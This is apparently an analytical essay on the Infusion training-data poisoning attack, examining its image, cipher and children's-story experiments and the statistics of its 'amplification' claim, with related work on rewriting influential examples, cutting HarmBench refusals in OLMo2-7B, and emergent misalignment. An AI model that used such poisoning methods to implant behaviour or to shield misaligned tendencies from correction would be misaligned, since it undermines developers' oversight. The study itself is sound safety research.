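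A network can lay the letters around the circle in several ways. At frequency k, letter x sits at the angle 2πkx/N, so the whole alphabet goes around the circle k times. Adding the shift s turns that angle by 2πks/N. The network can calculate the result from the sines and cosines of the two separate angles, because

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and a similar identity holds for the sine. It then scores every candidate output letter z with cos(2πk(x + s − z)/N). This is 1 for the correct letter and usually less for the others.

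Suppose z is the letter that some other shift t would give, so z = x + t. The letter x then cancels, and adding up the frequencies the network uses, each with a weight aₖ, gives

score(d) = Σₖ aₖ cos(2πkd/N), where d = t − s

The network's confidence in a wrong shift therefore depends only on that shift's distance from the right one, so shifts 3 and 5 should be as easy to confuse as shifts 10 and 12.

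A frequency cannot separate two shifts at all if kd is a multiple of N, because the cosine is then 1, the same as for the correct answer. At frequency 13 in a 26-letter alphabet, A lands on one side of the circle, B on the opposite side, C back with A, and so on. All this frequency can register is whether a letter's number is odd or even, so it cannot tell apart two shifts that differ by an even number. The others are much less limited (frequencies above N/2 repeat the lower ones):

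| Alphabet | Frequencies | Differences they cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| 26 letters | 13 | every even difference |
| 26 letters | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 13 |
| 26 letters | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | none |
| 29 letters | 1 to 14 | none |

Since 29 is prime, kd can be a multiple of 29 only if k or d is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect for modular addition in general. When a frequency shares a factor with N, the numbers fall into groups called cosets, and the response is the same for every number in a group.

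### When a blind frequency matters

It is tempting to conclude that a 26-letter model must find even differences harder, but this depends on how much weight it puts on frequency 13. Take a model that uses every frequency, with a weight of 1 on frequencies 1 to 12. The gap between the score of the correct shift and that of a wrong one comes out as follows:

| Weight on frequency 13 | Gap, even difference | Gap, odd difference |
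|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 13 |
| 1 | 13 | 14 |

Frequency 13 adds twice its weight to the gap when two shifts differ by an odd number, and nothing when they differ by an even number. Shifts that differ by an even number are therefore easier to confuse only if frequency 13 has more than half the weight of each of the other frequencies. If it has no weight, shifts that differ by an odd number are slightly easier to confuse. In the 29-letter alphabet, equal weights put every wrong shift at the same distance, 14.5, from the correct one.

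Real networks use only some of the available frequencies. McCracken and colleagues report that the transformers Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight, and show that the number grows roughly with the logarithm of N. If a network used a random four of the thirteen frequencies, frequency 13 would be among them less than a third of the time.

A network with few frequencies also separates some shifts more than others when the alphabet has a prime number of letters. In the 29-letter alphabet, frequency 1 distinguishes every shift, but it separates neighbouring shifts by only 0.02 out of a possible 2. Across prime and composite values of N, McCracken and colleagues found that N had little effect on what networks learned, except that a frequency dividing N sometimes had fewer neurons. The arithmetic therefore suggests why a 26-letter cipher might be easier for an attack to exploit, but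 it doesn't show that this particular model had the weakness.

### What the attack did to the ciphers

Rosser and colleagues ran the attack on every pair of a prompted shift and a target shift. This took 1,517 experiments, 26² = 676 for one alphabet and 29² = 841 for the other. For each pair, they measured the cross-entropy of text encrypted with the target shift when the prompt asked for the other shift.

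Before the attack, this cross-entropy depended mainly on the difference between the two shifts, as the rotation account predicts. This pattern is weaker evidence than Nanda and colleagues had, because a model that assigned high probability to the correct shift and equally low probability to every wrong one would produce it without representing the shifts on a circle.

The attack could change the model's probabilities but rarely changed what it would write. In one example from the 29-letter alphabet, the prompt asked for shift 16 and the attack's target was shift 9. Shift 9 gained more probability than any other wrong shift, but the model remained confident in 16. Rosser and colleagues found that small edits could do little to change a model that was already very sure of its answer, and that larger edits made the model incoherent.

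Rosser and colleagues measured success by subtracting the change in the target shift's cross-entropy from the average change for the other shifts, so a positive score means the target improved more. In the 26-letter alphabet, scores were higher when the two shifts differed by an even number than when the difference had no factor in common with 26. In the 29-letter alphabet, where no difference shares a factor with 29, scores were lower throughout. They suggest that the attack exploits frequencies the model has learned, and that an alphabet of prime length offers fewer of them. The evidence is limited, because it compares only two alphabets and the models trained on them may differ in other ways.

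This explanation also doesn't fit part of the result. Rosser and colleagues describe horizontal bands in their map of the 26-letter results, where each row is a prompted shift and each column a target. The attack did worse in the rows for 11, 17 and 21, which share no factor with 26, and better in rows for shifts that do. The blind-frequency explanation depends on the difference between the two shifts, so it predicts diagonal stripes. It doesn't explain why the attack should do worse on a prompted shift of 11 whatever the target is.

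The starting probabilities cannot explain the bands either. If the starting cross-entropy depends only on the difference between shifts, every row contains the same values in a different order and so has the same average. Something else about the prompted shift must have made some rows easier to attack. The starting pattern was only approximate, so small differences between rows could have contributed, but the bands look more like differences in sensitivity to the attack than like amplification of outputs that were already likely.

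Finally, Rosser and colleagues correlated the starting cross-entropy with the change in cross-entropy across pairs. The correlation was 0.359 for the 26-letter alphabet and 0.650 for the 29-letter one. A successful attack makes the change negative, so a positive correlation means that cross-entropy tended to fall more for targets where it started lower, which are the targets the model already gave a higher probability. This is their evidence for the claim that Infusion primarily amplifies existing behaviour. Oddly, the correlation was stronger for the 29-letter alphabet, where the attack did worse.

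### Animals in children's stories

The last set of experiments used a language model with about 8 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million simple stories. Rosser and colleagues chose ten animals and tried to make the model predict one where the story called for another, such as "cat" in place of "bee". They ran one experiment for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different animals. In each, they edited 100 of the last 64,000 stories and repeated the final 1,000 training steps. Each edit replaced around 19 tokens, or a tenth of a story.

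Some of the edits made some sense, but a person would not have thought of them. To make the model produce "cat" instead of "bee", the procedure removed "cat" from one story and added words such as "bee" and "hive". A filter that looked for stories demonstrating the target behaviour would probably miss this story.

In most experiments, the attack raised the target animal's probability relative to the correct animal's. It also raised the target's probability more than those of the eight uninvolved animals, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.43. This means the average difference was 0.43 standard deviations, a modest effect that varied a lot between pairs. The target became more likely than the correct animal at only about 0.1% of the positions where the correct animal belonged.

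Rosser and colleagues list several reasons the attack might weaken here. The model was larger and had far more training data than in the other experiments, the influence estimates were less accurate, and words cannot change by small amounts the way pixels can. Any of these could produce a weak result even if language models were easy to teach new behaviour.

### The case for amplification

Rosser and colleagues conclude from these results that Infusion, in its current form, is better understood as a way to express tendencies a model already has than as a way to install new ones. They expect it may work better on large pre-trained models, which have already learned most behaviours an attacker might want. They also raise the possibility that such attacks could bring out hidden misaligned behaviour, or help it survive a developer's attempts to train it away.

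This is a reasonable description of what the attack achieved, but the experiments can't compare strengthening old behaviour with installing new behaviour, because none of the targets was really new. The classifier could already recognise all ten classes, the cipher model could already encrypt with the target shift when prompted, and the story model's training data included all ten animals. Each attack tried to make the model give a familiar output for the wrong input. Some targets were less likely than others, but a test of installing behaviour would need at least some that the model could not produce under any fair prompt, such as a cipher absent from its training data.

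The image results are also hard to reconcile with the general conclusion. The attack often made the classifier choose labels it had considered very unlikely, though the same method failed to overcome a confident cipher model. If Infusion can only express existing tendencies, then a probability of a fraction of a percent must count as a tendency. A simpler reading is that the attack shifts log-odds by a large amount in the image experiments and a small amount in the others, and that a small shift changes the output only when the target was already close to being the most likely option.

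### Later versions and related experiments

The correlations appear in the paper's third version, from March 2026. Rosser and colleagues have since revised it at least twice and presented it at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the work so far, but two later projects test parts of the method on larger language models.

In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, examined whether influential examples are good places to intervene. They worked with four open-weight language models and a desirable behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Influence functions ranked the fine-tuning examples by how much each one should encourage this. Luo and colleagues then took 2.5% of the examples from either end of the ranking, kept the questions and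 replaced the answers with statements that the model could not answer. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after fine-tuning:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most encouraging examples rewritten | Most discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
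| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting influential examples worked better than rewriting random ones in every model. Rewriting them to encourage answering had the opposite effect. When Luo and colleagues instead deleted the same examples or doubled their weight, the effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction.

In three of the four models, the largest gain came from examples that had originally discouraged abstention. Luo and colleagues also tried selecting the questions that the model's activations most strongly indicated were unanswerable. Rewriting those examples to encourage abstention helped much less, probably because many of their answers were already abstentions and there was little to change.

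Infusion reports a similar result for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. Rewriting the most encouraging examples to comply lowered the model's score on HarmBench, a set of such requests, from 0.84 to 0.42, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.63. On another set of harmful prompts, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones. The choice of examples may not matter much if the new answers are explicit enough.

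Luo and colleagues point out that Infusion changed behaviour reliably only on images. Their own results suggest that Infusion's effect on language was weak at least partly because its edits were mild. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Luo and colleagues changed about sixteen times as large a share of the data and spelled out the desired behaviour, which Infusion avoids. Their experiments also don't show that rewriting data can create new behaviour, because all four models already declined more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

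Infusion's first author also co-led a project on the reverse problem, removing behaviour by removing data. For *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and looked for the examples responsible for seven of its habits, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, or telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% of examples that various methods rated most responsible for a habit, then trained again. For nearly every habit, this worked no better than removing 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet the retrained model wrote it just as often.

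A control experiment by Rosser and Lee raises doubts about the influence estimates themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. After training on the mixture, 18.7% of the model's answers to a set of test questions showed emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour learned from a narrow set of bad examples. Removing half the data at random lowered the rate to 13.9%, and removing the half selected by the kind of influence approximation used in Infusion lowered it to 12.2%. When another language model read the examples and picked out the bad ones for removal, the rate fell to zero. Influence scores can evidently be poor at finding the data that caused a behaviour and still, as Luo and colleagues found, be good at finding places to change it.

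Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven habits were already in the model before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant character that almost any assistant-like data brings out. When they trained only on coding problems, all the habits appeared to some degree except refusing harmful requests. This is an amplification account of ordinary fine-tuning, and it is better supported than the one for Infusion because it includes a behaviour that did not follow the pattern. Some of the evidence may not hold up. Removing all the bold formatting from the training data did not change the model's use of bold, but a commenter on Rosser and Lee's post who tried a quick replication found that removing it from the right examples did reduce it.

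Refusal was the exception throughout. Filtering reduced it, and training on coding problems alone did not increase it. When Rosser and Lee mixed the examples most associated with refusal into the coding data, the model began to refuse again. They conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to refuse, but that the model already had most of the other habits and fine-tuning only brought them out.

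## What a baseline–change correlation can and cannot show

Rosser and colleagues base their amplification claim mainly on two correlations, 0.359 for the 26-letter cipher and 0.650 for the 29-letter one. Both are baseline–change correlations, which relate a starting value to the change that followed. Here the starting value is a shift's cross-entropy before the attack. A correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the relationship between two quantities fits a straight line.

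Medical statisticians have long distrusted this kind of correlation. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, report that in many trials of blood-pressure drugs, blood pressure fell most in the patients who started with the highest readings. Researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in severe cases, but the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

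The cipher correlations deserve the same scrutiny. The calculations below start from the published figures and sometimes use invented numbers to show what could have happened. Rosser and colleagues did not do these calculations.

### The two cipher correlations

A positive correlation supports amplification only if "change" means cross-entropy after the attack minus cross-entropy before it. If it means before minus after, a positive correlation would show that the least likely shifts gained most, which is close to the opposite conclusion. Rosser and colleagues don't state the direction explicitly, but their targeting score makes it fairly clear. The score is the other shifts' average change minus the target's, and a positive score counts as success. If the target's cross-entropy falls from 10 to 9 while the others stay the same, after minus before gives the target a change of −1 and a score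 of +1. Before minus after would give a score of −1, so a successful attack would count as a failure. The correlation presumably also uses after minus before.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the attack's effect that a straight-line fit to the starting point accounts for. This share is 13% for the 26-letter alphabet and 42% for the 29-letter one, so most of the variation is unexplained in both cases.

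A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If an attack changed every cross-entropy by a thousandth of its starting value, r would be 1, but nobody would notice any difference in what the model wrote. So the correlation can be higher for the alphabet where the attack worked less well without any contradiction. But that result fits poorly with the claim that the attack amplified existing tendencies, because the link to those tendencies should then probably be clearest where the attack worked best.

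The choice of runs may also distort the correlation. The 1,517 runs cover every pair of shifts, including the 55 cases in which the target was the shift the prompt already asked for. In those cases the cross-entropy started near zero, far below its starting value in all the others, and such outliers can dominate a correlation. Rosser and colleagues do not say whether they included these cases in theirs.

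Suppose that in the 29-letter alphabet the 812 wrong shifts start at 10 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The attack raises them by 1 nat on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the rise does not depend on the starting value. The 29 correct shifts start at zero and stay there. The correlation over all 841 cases is then 0.31, entirely because of the correct shifts. If the wrong shifts had instead fallen by 1 nat on average, the correlation would be −0.31. Recalculating it without the correct shifts would require no new training.

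The individual cases also aren't independent. The starting cross-entropy depended mostly on the difference between the two shifts, so the 26-letter alphabet gives closer to 26 distinct starting values than 676. This affects Fisher's test of whether the two correlations really differ. The test converts each correlation, r, to ½ log[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent points, then divides the gap between the two converted values by the standard error of that gap. A result, z, of more than about 2 conventionally counts as a real difference.

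| What counts as one independent point | 26 letters | 29 letters | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair of shifts | 676 | 841 | 7.7 |
| Each difference between shifts | 26 | 29 | 1.4 |
| Each difference, ignoring its direction | 14 | 15 | 1.0 |

The last row applies if a shift three places too far is as easy to confuse with the right one as a shift three places short, which the rotation account predicts. With 26 independent points, the 95% interval around 0.359 runs from −0.03 to 0.66, so that correlation could be zero. With 29 points, the interval around 0.650 runs from 0.37 to 0.82. These intervals are rough and probably too wide, because the horizontal bands in the 26-letter results show that the effect of the attack also varied between pairs with the same difference. But all the cases for one alphabet seem to come from a single starting model, and testing more pairs can't make up for that.

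### Mathematical coupling

Let B be the value before the attack and A the value after it. The change, A − B, contains B, so the baseline appears on both sides of the comparison. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling. The covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together and has the same sign as their correlation, is

cov(A − B, B) = cov(A, B) − var(B)

If A and B are independent random numbers with the same variance σ², the first term on the right is zero and the covariance is −σ². The change has variance 2σ², so the correlation is −σ²/(σ × √2σ) = −1/√2, or about −0.71. High values tend to fall and low ones tend to rise because the second draw is unrelated to the first.

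Subtracting the later value from the earlier one, instead of the reverse, makes the same artefact positive. *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change*, a web page from the British brain-research unit MRC CBU, illustrates this with ten pairs of random numbers. The correlation between the earlier number and the drop to the later one was 0.60.

Before and after values are rarely independent in practice. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive the general formula

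corr(A − B, B) = (ρs_A − s_B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρs_As_B)

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations after and before, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of values. If the standard deviations are equal, the result is −0.50 for ρ = 0.5, −0.22 for ρ = 0.9 and −0.07 for ρ = 0.99. It is positive only if ρ is greater than s_B/s_A. (The article's text prints this ratio upside down, but the condition follows from its formula.)

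Since ρ can't exceed 1, a positive baseline–change correlation requires s_A to be larger than s_B. The cross-entropies in the cipher experiment must therefore have been more spread out after the attacks than before. If the change is calculated as after minus before, coupling pushes the correlation down, so the most common objection to baseline–change correlations does not account for these two correlations. With the opposite subtraction, a correlation of 0.650 would be close to what chance alone produces.

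### Noise in the starting value

Measurement error causes a related problem. A patient whose blood pressure happens to be unusually high on the first visit will probably have a lower reading on the second, whether or not the drug works. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens because an extreme reading is often partly due to luck that is unlikely to recur.

Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, separate the true values from the noise. True starting values vary with variance γ², and each measurement adds independent noise with variance δ². The true change has a slope β with respect to the true starting value, so β = 0 means the size of the effect does not depend on where a patient starts. A researcher who plots the measured change against the measured starting value will find, on average, the slope

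(βγ² − δ²) / (γ² + δ²)

If the change does not really depend on the starting value, the expected slope of change against measured baseline is −δ²/(γ² + δ²), where γ² is the variance of the true baseline values and δ² is the variance of the measurement noise. If the true variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, the slope is −0.25/1.25 = −0.2. For blood pressure, where people's true values differ with a standard deviation of about 13.6 units and one person's readings vary with a standard deviation of 9.1, the expected slope is −0.31 even if the drug lowers everyone's pressure by the same amount.

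Noise can also hide amplification. If the true slope is +0.1 and the variances are again 1 and 0.25, the measured slope is (0.1 − 0.25)/1.25 = −0.12, so an investigator would get the direction of the effect wrong.

The cross-entropy of a fixed model on a fixed text has no measurement error in the ordinary sense, because measuring it again gives the same number. If the question is what attacks do to models of a certain kind, the noise comes from choices that could have gone differently, such as the test texts, the random starting parameters and the order of the training data. This noise was probably small in the cipher experiment, where each attacked model restarted from a saved copy of the original and repeated only the last of ten passes through the data.

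Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gives an example from language models that involves no attack. He asked two successive versions of Llama, and two versions of Qwen, 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. The newer Llama was 1.6 percentage points better overall, but this small gain was the net result of large changes in both directions. Among the questions he could analyse that the older Llama had answered correctly at most 20% of the time, the newer one did clearly better on 163 and worse on none. Among those the older Llama had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, the newer one did clearly worse on 105 and better on none.

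Cacioli attributes this pattern to regression towards the middle of the scale, but noise from using ten answers per question can explain little of it. He estimated that 97% of the variation between questions in the older Llama's scores was repeatable, so noise alone would produce a slope of only about −0.03. The limits of the scale matter more, since a score of zero can't get any lower. He also added to the effect by excluding questions that both versions always got wrong, which meant that of the questions the older version always got wrong, only those that improved were left.

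He also compared the number of clear changes with the number he got after randomly swapping the version labels. For Llama, clear improvements and clear deteriorations both exceeded the chance level. For Qwen, the 254 deteriorations were within the range that swapped labels could produce.

### Attempts to correct for it

P. D. Oldham proposed in 1962 that researchers correlate the change with the average of the two measurements instead of with the first. The covariance is then

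cov(A − B, (A + B)/2) = ½[var(A) − var(B)]

The terms that contain both A and B cancel out. In MRC CBU's example with ten random pairs, this kind of test reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.16. The errors in A and B also cancel if they are equally large.

Oldham's correlation tests only whether the values became more spread out, which can happen for several reasons. Suppose starting values have a variance of 1, and an attack changes each by a random amount that is unrelated to the starting value and has a variance of 0.25. The variance afterwards is 1.25, and Oldham's correlation is 0.24. On the cross-entropy scale, this would look like amplification. An attack would produce this false signal if it worked well on some targets and badly on others for reasons unrelated to how likely the targets were before the attack.

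The statistician Nils Blomqvist took a different approach in 1977. If k is the share of the baseline's variance that comes from noise, the true slope is

β = (measured slope + k) / (1 − k)

In the example with variances of 1 and 0.25, k is 0.2. The correction changes a measured slope of −0.2 to 0 and one of −0.12 to +0.1, both of which are correct. Chiolero and colleagues tested this and other methods on simulated body-mass data from 500 children, repeated a thousand times. Blomqvist's method was right on average, whether the children's growth rates varied a little or a lot, but it was biased when the researcher used the wrong value of k. Oldham's method was inaccurate in most scenarios.

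Fontanari and Santos are less enthusiastic about Blomqvist's estimate. In their simulations with 100 subjects, its variance was about twice that of the uncorrected slope, so in any one study it could easily be further from the true value. With fewer than 50 subjects, it became unstable and sometimes gave extreme results. Sample size probably explains much of the disagreement, and the cipher data fall below 50 if each alphabet has only 26 or 29 independent points.

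Their harshest criticism is of a correction by Donald Berry and colleagues that became popular in ecology. It uses only the before and after measurements, with no separate estimate of noise, and always raises the slope by one minus the correlation between the two sets of measurements. If the changes are again random with a variance of 0.25, and there is no measurement error, the uncorrected slope is correctly zero, but the correction raises it to +0.11. A researcher who applied it to cross-entropies could therefore find amplification where there is none.

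In a study of blue tits, longer telomeres (the protective ends of chromosomes) appeared to shorten faster, with an uncorrected slope of 0.77. Blomqvist's method reduced the slope to 0.52, and Berry's method reduced it to about zero. Fontanari and Santos recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and comparing it with the slope that noise alone would produce. That expected slope is R − 1, where R is the repeatable share of the variance. The blue tit study measured loss, so the sign is reversed, and the expected slope was 0.521. The 95% interval around the observed slope ran from 0.517 to 1.037, so noise could just about account for the result.

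This approach requires an estimate of R, which two measurements per subject can't provide. In a study of 30 lizards, the ones that tolerated heat best at the start gained the least tolerance from exposure to heat. Noise could explain this if R was below about 0.585, but not if R was as high as it is for human blood pressure. Machine-learning researchers can estimate R more easily than ecologists, because they can train a model again with a different random seed.

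### The scale of measurement

Even without noise, the correlation depends on the scale. Suppose an attack adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of every target. It treats all targets alike, yet the changes look quite different in other units:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0027 | +0.0017 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | +0.13 | −0.84 |
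| 0.5 | 0.73 | +0.23 | −0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | +0.06 | −0.07 |

Across these four targets, the correlation between starting value and change is +0.19 for probabilities and −0.86 for cross-entropies. In log-odds, the slope of change against starting value is zero. Someone who plotted probabilities might report weak amplification, while someone who plotted cross-entropies might report that the attack mostly strengthened unlikely behaviours.

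The measurement scale also affects how large an attack's effect appears. Rosser and colleagues report an effect size of 0.84 standard deviations for the 2,000 image attacks when they measure the change in probability, and 2.86 for the same runs when they measure the change in log-odds.

For the ciphers, the choice between cross-entropy and log-odds matters less than this table suggests. The model gave the correct shift a very high probability, so the wrong shifts had tiny probabilities, where cross-entropy is almost exactly the log-odds with the sign reversed. The two scales differ mainly for the correct shifts, which is another reason to exclude them.

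### Sharpening

A more serious alternative explanation is that the attacks made the model more confident in general. Suppose every wrong shift's cross-entropy rises by 10%. A shift that started at 5 nats rises by 0.5, one that started at 10 rises by 1, and so on. The change is always a tenth of the baseline, so r is exactly 1. But every wrong shift has become less likely, including whichever one the attacker wanted. The attack would have failed completely and still produced a perfect "amplification" correlation. (The lost probability goes to the correct shift, which was already close to certainty and barely changes.)

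The opposite change is a general loss of confidence. If it lowers every wrong shift's cross-entropy by 10%, every target becomes more likely and r is −1. Such general changes do occur. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), fine-tuning on Arabic made some already well-calibrated language models spread their probabilities more evenly, without shifting them towards the right answers. The effect was largest in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

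Sharpening that stretches the baseline by 10% could produce both cipher correlations. If the attack's other effects are unrelated to the baseline, r is 0.65 when their standard deviation is 12% of the baseline's and 0.36 when it is 26%. An attack that has large effects on some of its targets adds more variation, which lowers the correlation. Sharpening would therefore explain why the correlation was higher for the alphabet where the attack did worse. That pattern is hard to explain if the correlation reflects targeted amplification.

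The targeting score doesn't remove this effect. Under a 10% stretch, a target that starts at 8 nats rises by 0.8 while other shifts that average 10 rise by 1, for a score of +0.2. A target that starts at 12 rises by 1.2 and scores −0.2. The likelier shifts are therefore counted as successes even though the attack didn't favour them. If shifts that differ by an even number started with a lower cross-entropy in the 26-letter model, sharpening could explain part of their higher scores.

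The original and attacked models all had ten passes through the data, so the reason can't be extra training, which often makes a model more confident. The edits themselves might be the reason. Rosser and colleagues report a random-noise control for the images but none for the ciphers, so it is unclear what a hundred arbitrary edits would do to the cipher model.

### A better test

The cipher model is small, so repeating the experiment in a way that distinguishes these explanations would take fairly little compute. Similar steps would work for attacks on larger models.

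The targets need to include behaviours that start near zero. An investigator could pick equal numbers with starting probabilities of around one in ten, one in a thousand and one in a million, plus some that the model cannot produce under any fair prompt, such as shifts left out of its training data. The answers should be similar in length, because a longer answer starts out less likely regardless of the model's skill. Counting sampled replies won't work for the rarest behaviours. With ten answers per question, Cacioli had to exclude 52% of the questions for Llama and 67% for Qwen because they scored at the bottom or top of the scale in both versions. An investigator can instead use the model's probabilities to tell one in a thousand from one in a million without sampling.

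The baseline and the change should come from separate training runs. The investigator trains one model and uses it only to measure starting values. They then use a different random seed to train an attacked model and an unattacked control, which gets the same amount of training on the unedited data in the same order. The change is the difference between the attacked model and the control. Noise in the baseline no longer enters the change, so an attack that does nothing gives an average slope of zero instead of −0.2. Baseline noise still shrinks the measured slope, so a true slope of 0.1 appears as 0.08. Dividing by the repeatability of 0.8 corrects this.

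Chiolero and colleagues describe the medical equivalent, which is to take the baseline measurement twice, and caution that this fails if the errors in the two measurements are correlated. Models that branch from the same partly trained copy would have this problem. In the cipher experiment, the original model served as both baseline and control, so any chance effect of its last pass through the training data affected both.

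A fine-tuning attack on a published model has only one starting model. In that case the investigator can measure the baseline on half of the test prompts and the change on the other half, and fine-tune with several seeds. Comparing the attacked model and the control under identical conditions also helps. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a similar pairing of 1,300 test runs, in which researchers compared each fine-tuned model with the original on the same scenario so that its quirks cancelled out.

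Another control should be a model trained on random edits of the same size. It shows how much damaging any hundred documents sharpens or flattens the model's predictions, and whether the influence calculations contributed anything. We can't assume they did in language models, because Luo and colleagues cite several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers reweighted or removed training examples.

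An investigator can also check for sharpening within each attacked model. In the 29-letter cipher, every attack leaves 27 wrong shifts untargeted. The investigator fits a line that predicts these shifts' log-odds in the attacked model from their log-odds in the control, and counts only the target's departure from that line as a targeted effect. If the attack only multiplied all the log-odds by 1.1, the departure would be zero for every target.

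The main result is then the slope of the targeted effect on the starting log-odds. Unlike r, the slope measures how much the effect changes with the starting value. With a slope of 0.1, a target that starts ten units higher gains one unit more. Alternatively, one regression can cover both attacked and control models, predicting the final value from the starting value and the group, as Clifton and Clifton recommend for clinical trials. They assume that the treatment works equally well from every starting point. That assumption is in doubt here, so the regression needs an extra term for the difference between the two groups' slopes. With the variances used above and a true slope of 0.1 for the targeted effect, this regression would give a slope of 0.88 for the attacked models and 0.80 for the controls.

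The same regression helps when the predictor is something other than the target's starting probability, such as the strength of an internal direction. A simple correlation between that property and the change would also reflect any link between the property and the starting probability, as *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2019) explains.

Reporting each repeated run separately shows how much the result varies by chance. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) does this for the correlation between how linearly a model represents a type of fact before fine-tuning and how well that knowledge generalises afterwards. For one model, Granite-4.2-3B, three fine-tuning runs gave correlations of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.78 across 17 types of fact, each with a margin of error of more than 0.2 either way.

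The investigator can test whether the slope could be due to chance by shuffling the effects among the targets and seeing how often a slope that steep appears. Ecologists have often shuffled the final measurements instead. Fontanari and Santos point out that this tests the assumption that the final measurements are unrelated to the initial ones, which would itself be a drastic effect, with a slope of −1. Shuffling effects makes sense once the baseline comes from a separate run, but related cases have to be shuffled as a group. In the 29-letter cipher, the 29 effects for a difference of 3 might swap places with the 29 for a difference of 7, each staying in its own row of the map so that any horizontal bands remain intact. If differences of 3 and −3 behave alike, they should move as a pair. Shuffling all 812 wrong-shift cases one by one would treat them as independent and make weak slopes look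 significant.

### What each hypothesis predicts

With noise out of the way, the possible accounts of what an attack does lead to different results:

| What the attack does | Slope of log-odds change on starting log-odds | Targets that start near zero | Outputs nobody targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens only what the model already produces at a measurable rate | Positive, perhaps with a sudden cut-off | No more change than under random edits | Little change |
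| Strengthens likely behaviours more easily | Positive | Some gain, but less for the same number of edits | Little change |
| Pushes every target equally | Zero | The same gain in log-odds, though the behaviour may stay rare | Little change |
| Installs the target to the same final level wherever it starts | Close to −1 | As likely as the other targets afterwards | Little change |
| Sharpens the model in general | Positive before correction, zero after it | Even less likely than before | Spread out in the same proportion |

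A slope of zero would not prove that the attack taught the model anything new. In Li and Liu's formula for pure reweighting, training adds a reward term to the starting log-odds, and that term does not depend on their value. If every target earns the same reward, pure amplification therefore gives a slope of exactly zero. If the baseline and the change share the same noise, a true slope of +0.1 is also measured as zero when the noise variance is a tenth of the variance of the true baselines. A curved relationship can produce a slope of zero too, for instance if attacks work best on targets of middling probability.

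A positive slope is not conclusive either. Behaviours that start out likely tend to differ from unlikely ones in other ways, such as how much similar text the training data contained, and one of those differences may make them easy to strengthen. To find out whether an attack depends on something the model already has, researchers need to remove or block that thing and test whether the attack still works.

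An investigator also cannot extend a line fitted to familiar targets to unfamiliar ones. The cipher model had already learned every shift that Rosser and colleagues tried to make it use. If an attack needed no more edits to install a shift the model had never seen than to install a familiar one, the claim that attacks amplify more easily than they create would be false for that model, even if the correlation among familiar shifts were strong.

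## Studies that predict the effect of training from the starting model

The cipher models were small and had already learned every shift that the attack was meant to bring out. Other researchers have measured a property of a larger or more widely used model before training, then checked how well it predicted the result. Their findings seem to conflict. In some studies, a behaviour was more likely to appear after training if the model had already shown traces of it. In others, the training material to which the model had assigned the lowest probability had the largest effect.

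### Harmful answers after narrow fine-tuning

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on narrow sets of examples, such as insecure code, risky financial advice or bad medical advice. They then asked the models unrelated questions, 50 or 100 times each, and had other language models score the answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning lowered the scores much more on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the pre-trained model, the version from before developers taught it to follow instructions and avoid harm, could explain this variation.

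For each question, the study compared the pre-trained model's average score with the score after narrow fine-tuning. The correlation averaged 0.28 over 16 runs on a set of 24 questions, 0.30 over seven runs on 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark, and 0.30 over five runs on 1,414 everyday questions. It was significant at the 1% level in most runs on the two larger sets, but in none on the smallest. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation between questions.

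The pre-trained model was not the one they fine-tuned. They started from the instruct model, which had been through the developers' later training and gave almost no harmful answers. The scores for one run, in which they trained the coding version of Qwen2.5 on insecure code, show how different the three stages can be:

| Topic of the question | Pre-trained | Instruct | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
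| Making a quick buck | 86.6 | 97.1 | 79.8 |
| Feeling bored | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Gender roles | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
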